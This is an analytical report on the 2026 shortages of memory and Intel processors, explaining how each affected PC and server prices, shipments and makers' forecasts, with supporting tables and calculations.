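When buyers want more of a part than its makers can supply, the price can rise until enough buyers give up, or it can stay close to its old level while the makers decide who goes without.

Suppose buyers want 100 chips at the old price, the factories can supply 90, and a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.2%. The makers would have to raise the price by about 69% (0.9^(−1/0.2) ≈ 1.69) to bring demand down to 90 chips. If they raise it by only 10%, buyers still want about 98 chips, and about eight orders go unfilled. Supply is 10 chips below demand at the old price in both cases, so a small price rise does not prove that a shortage is small.

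Memory mostly followed the first course. A PC needs DRAM as working memory and usually flash memory for storage, and both are largely standard products. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and a PC maker can usually switch between them after some testing. Large buyers typically renegotiate prices every quarter or month, and traders sell the rest on an open market. A cloud company that offers more money can therefore get memory that would otherwise have gone into laptops. A PC maker can also stretch its supply by putting 8 gigabytes in a machine instead of 16.

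Processors mostly followed the second course. The number of suppliers explains little of this, because memory is nearly as concentrated as x86 processors, which have only two big suppliers. Laptop design matters more. A laptop's circuit board accepts one company's processors, and usually only one family of them, so the PC maker has a single supplier once the design is finished. It also cannot stretch a limited supply by putting less in each laptop, as it can with memory.

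Intel could have charged much more for its scarcest chips. It probably held back because it sells to the same few PC makers every year and was already losing market share to AMD. A customer that paid double in April could design its next laptops around AMD's chips. Raising prices moderately and allocating chips let Intel protect its most valuable customers at the expense of the others.

TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) reported in March that some memory parts for notebooks were scarce as well as expensive. Processor prices also rose, though far less than memory prices.

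### How the prices compared

DRAM cost PC makers about five times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Gartner cited in *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026). Judging by Intel's accounts, price increases made its PC processors at most about 13% more expensive over the same period.

*The Global PC Market Declined By 4.9% Versus Last Year* (Mujtaba, 2026) linked to a warning from the investment bank Jefferies that memory prices would rise a further 50% in the third quarter and 40% in the fourth, which would more than double them again (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1). The largest broad increase reported for Intel's processors in the autumn was 10%.

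In March, TrendForce estimated how much the two increases would raise the price of a mainstream laptop that sold for $900 in early 2025 if the brand and the shops kept their usual margins.

| | Before the increases | After the increases |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage, share of parts cost | About 15% | Over 30% |
| Memory, storage and processor, share of parts cost | About 45% | About 58% |
| Retail price, with dearer memory and storage only | $900 | Over 30% higher, or more than $1,170 |
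| Retail price, with a dearer processor as well | $900 | Nearly 40% higher, or almost $1,260 |

Memory and storage therefore account for more than three-quarters of the estimated increase, even though the processor was originally the more expensive part, at about 30% of the parts cost (45% minus 15%).

The processor's contribution may have been even smaller. If the retail price rises in proportion to the cost of parts, a 15% increase in the processor's price adds 4.5%, or about $40, to a $900 laptop. The 5–10% increase that ODMs reported in April would add only $14 to $27. TrendForce also expected Intel to raise prices on better processors in the second quarter, which may be why its estimate allows for a larger increase.

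Memory was probably adding more to the cost of a laptop by the summer. If all memory and storage had become five times as expensive, the laptop's parts would have cost 60% more (15% × 4). That is an upper limit, because Gartner's figure covers only DRAM and PC makers can install less of it. The March figure of nearly 40% is a calculation of what brands would need to charge, not what shoppers paid.

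### The second quarter

Shipments of laptop processors jumped once Intel could supply more of them, as you would expect if a lack of processors had been holding back PC production in the spring. According to Mercury Research figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the whole CPU market grew by more than 10% from the first quarter to the second, when it normally shrinks slightly. Dean McCarron, who runs Mercury, attributed this to a large increase in Intel's supply, especially of laptop chips. PC makers evidently had orders waiting, which supports their complaints in April.

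Some of those orders were for inventory. The research firm IDC found that PC makers and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises caused by memory. The jump in processor shipments therefore shows that PC makers wanted more chips than they had been getting, but not that all the chips went into computers people were waiting to buy.

Desktop processor shipments, by contrast, fell by over 20% from a year earlier, according to Mercury. Silva's *Analysts note 20% drop in desktop CPU shipments during Q2 2026* linked the fall to the higher cost of memory, storage, motherboards and graphics cards. Scarce Raptor Lake chips could have caused some of it, but Mercury's market shares suggest that weak demand mattered more. AMD's share of desktop processors rose from 32.2% to 34.9%, so in a market 20% smaller, AMD shipped about 13% fewer and Intel about 23% fewer. If the only problem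 had been that buyers couldn't get Intel's chips, AMD's desktop sales should have grown.

The number of finished PCs fell only a little. IDC first estimated 68.2 million for the second quarter, 4.9% fewer than a year earlier and the first decline after nine quarters of growth. It later revised the fall to 3.8% (*PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026). PC makers' revenue still rose because they raised prices faster than demand dropped, as happens when a part is expensive but available.

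Differences between brands somewhat support the claim about processors. TrendForce warned in March that small brands ran a greater risk of missing shipments, since large ones had steadier processor supply and better prices. In IDC's preliminary count, companies outside the top five shipped 10.5% fewer PCs, while Lenovo's shipments fell only 2.1%. But small brands also have less bargaining power when they buy memory, so memory could explain the difference instead.

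Apple, which designs its own processors, shipped 10.1% more. Intel's shortage may have held back Apple's rivals, but the low-cost MacBook Neo is at least as good an explanation for the growth. Apple also did much better than the market in the third quarter, when most PC makers had enough processors.

### The third quarter

PC shipments then fell by about a fifth. The four main research firms count different sets of machines, so their totals vary, but they agree closely on the size of the decline.

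| Research firm | PCs shipped, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Counterpoint | 57 million | −21% |
| Omdia | 58.1 million | −21.2% |
| Gartner | 55.4 million | −22.4% |

The Counterpoint figures come from EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026), and Omdia's come from Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3*. Omdia found that desktop and laptop shipments fell by similar amounts (23.5% and 20.6%), so the weakness had spread to laptops.

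Shipments of processors held up much better than shipments of PCs. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) put client CPU shipments at 60.8 million, which implies about 65 million a year earlier. Chipmakers therefore shipped roughly 4 million fewer processors, while PC makers shipped about 16 million fewer machines by either IDC's or Gartner's count. The CPU and PC counts don't cover exactly the same products, and processors ship weeks before the finished PCs. But the gap is too large to fit a general shortage of PC processors, and many of the chips must have gone into stock.

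Mercury's figures fit this account. According to *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026), the PC processor market shrank more than expected from the second quarter to the third, entirely because of laptop chips, which had jumped in the spring. Intel's desktop shipments were strong enough to lift its share of all x86 processors from 65.9% to 66.1%, its first gain since 2025. Desktop shipments were still 13% lower than a year earlier by Jon Peddie Research's count, partly because gamers had bought parts in late 2025 to avoid rising memory prices.

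Namrata Banerjee of Gartner blamed the fall in PC shipments on higher prices, scarce components and a lack of cheap models "rather than excess inventory". IDC put more weight on inventory, saying that shops and distributors were still selling PCs they had bought in the second quarter. Both causes stemmed from the memory shortage, because shops and distributors had bought many of those PCs early to avoid the price rises it caused. The surplus of processors gives some support to IDC's account.

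The pattern among brands had also changed. HP's shipments fell 30.9% and Dell's 25.4%, while those of the smaller brands Asus and Acer fell only 13.0% and 11.2%. If processors had still been the main problem, the brands with the strongest claim on Intel's supply should have done best. Gartner attributed HP's fall partly to its many price-sensitive customers, which suggests that the cost of the finished machine was part of the problem.

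The main exception was Core Series 3, Intel's line for cheap laptops. It was still sold out in October, according to 凤凰网科技's *英特尔陈立武：内存空前紧缺，客户发出PC需求放缓信号* (2026) ("Intel's Lip-Bu Tan: memory unprecedentedly tight, customers signal slowing PC demand"). Some makers of these laptops were probably still short of processors while the rest of the industry had too many.

### Intel's forecasts in April and October

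On 29 October, Tan told investors that customers had begun to signal a PC slowdown in recent weeks because of memory prices and availability. The correction had sped up over the previous two months. Martin reported that Tan expected these conditions to last "until memory availability and prices begin to normalize". Zinsner expected the slowdown to continue at least through the first half of 2027.

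Intel has an interest in blaming memory, since its own price increases also made PCs more expensive and its shortage had encouraged PC makers to order early. But Gartner also blamed memory and storage costs, and Counterpoint said higher prices had made it harder for consumers to justify replacing a PC. TrendForce's breakdown also gives processors a much smaller part in the price of a laptop.

Intel forecast that its client sales would fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, leaving them roughly 21% below the last quarter of 2025. Intel was earning more per processor than a year before, so the number of processors sold would probably fall even further. Counterpoint expected worldwide PC shipments in the fourth quarter to be 27% lower than a year earlier. McCarron said Intel and AMD both expected a fall of more than 20% in client processors.

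The 20% forecast is easy to confuse with Intel's April forecast that the whole industry's PC unit sales would fall by a low-double-digit percentage over the whole of 2026. Intel repeated that forecast in July. By October it expected a fall of about 12%, according to *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026) ("Intel: PCs collapse first, foundry still 'later'"), from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives IDC's forecast for the year as an 11.3% fall. Intel's April forecast was therefore about right for the year.

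Most of the decline came in the second half, when Intel expected unit sales to fall by more than 20%. If sales were split evenly between the two halves of 2025, a 12% fall for the year and a 22% fall in the second half would leave the first half only about 2% lower. In April, Intel had planned for a weaker second half but said orders were still "very robust" in all its businesses. Many of those orders turned out to be early purchases.

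In April, Intel listed memory, wafers and substrates as shortages that could hurt demand, but by July it mentioned only memory when explaining the expected fall in PC sales. It expected PC unit sales to drop by about another 10% in 2027. IDC did not expect the memory shortage to ease until early 2028.

### Servers

Processors and memory both stayed scarce in servers. Intel said in July that shortages of wafers, memory and substrates were the main obstacle for customers building AI data centres. The headline on Lee's report of Inventec's warning that month mentioned both memory and CPUs.

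Unlike in the PC market, expensive memory did not drive most server buyers away. 华尔街见闻 wrote that data-centre companies were still raising their bids for memory that PC makers could no longer afford. An AI company may lose more by leaving expensive accelerators idle than by overpaying for memory.

Paying more was less effective for getting processors quickly than for getting memory. A cloud company could outbid a laptop maker for existing memory, but a higher price could not produce more Intel 3 wafers or substrates within a few weeks. Most server processors were already going into servers, so there was no large group of other users to outbid. In April, DIGITIMES' sources said that memory for PCs was expensive but available, while PC processors were sometimes unavailable. The same contrast therefore fits server buyers reasonably well.

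Even so, chipmakers delivered 8.13 million server processors in the third quarter, according to Jon Peddie Research, up from 7.83 million in the second and 23% more than the 6.59 million delivered a year earlier. The firm said that demand still exceeded supply, and that the number of GPUs per CPU had risen in cloud inference, the running of finished AI models. In that part of the market, at least, CPU demand was growing because companies were building more data centres, not because they were giving each GPU more CPUs.

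No published figures show how many servers went unbuilt for lack of processors or for lack of memory. Each manufacturer would name whichever part it had less of as its problem. Since some companies would not discuss their shortages, it is impossible to say how common each shortage was.

This was still true in early December. The latest counts, published in mid-November for the third quarter, showed server processors growing while PC processors declined. Intel expected server CPU supply to stay tight until late 2027 or into 2028, about as long as IDC expected the memory shortage to last.

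### Where the April claim held

The claim that the processor shortage was worse than the memory shortage was right about availability for some PC makers for a few months, but it would have been wrong about prices throughout the year. PC dealers in Shenzhen still had processors to clear in early February, and Intel's supply caught up with much of the demand for laptop chips during the second quarter. DIGITIMES published its report about halfway between the two.

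| Buyers | Months of 2026 | Harder to get | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of cheap laptops and older Intel models | March to about June | Processors | Unfilled orders, then a jump in shipments when Intel's supply rose |
| Makers of industrial computers | At least April, with some improvement by May | Processors | They could get memory by paying more, but not the Intel chips they needed |
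| People building desktops | Spring onwards | Neither, but memory was the bigger obstacle | Shops had processors, and AMD's desktop shipments fell as well as Intel's |
| Most PC makers | July onwards | Memory | PC shipments fell far more than processor shipments |
| Makers of laptops with Core Series 3 | October | Possibly processors | Intel had sold out |
| Server makers and cloud companies | At least July to early December | Unclear, as both were short | Intel's statements and Inventec's warning |
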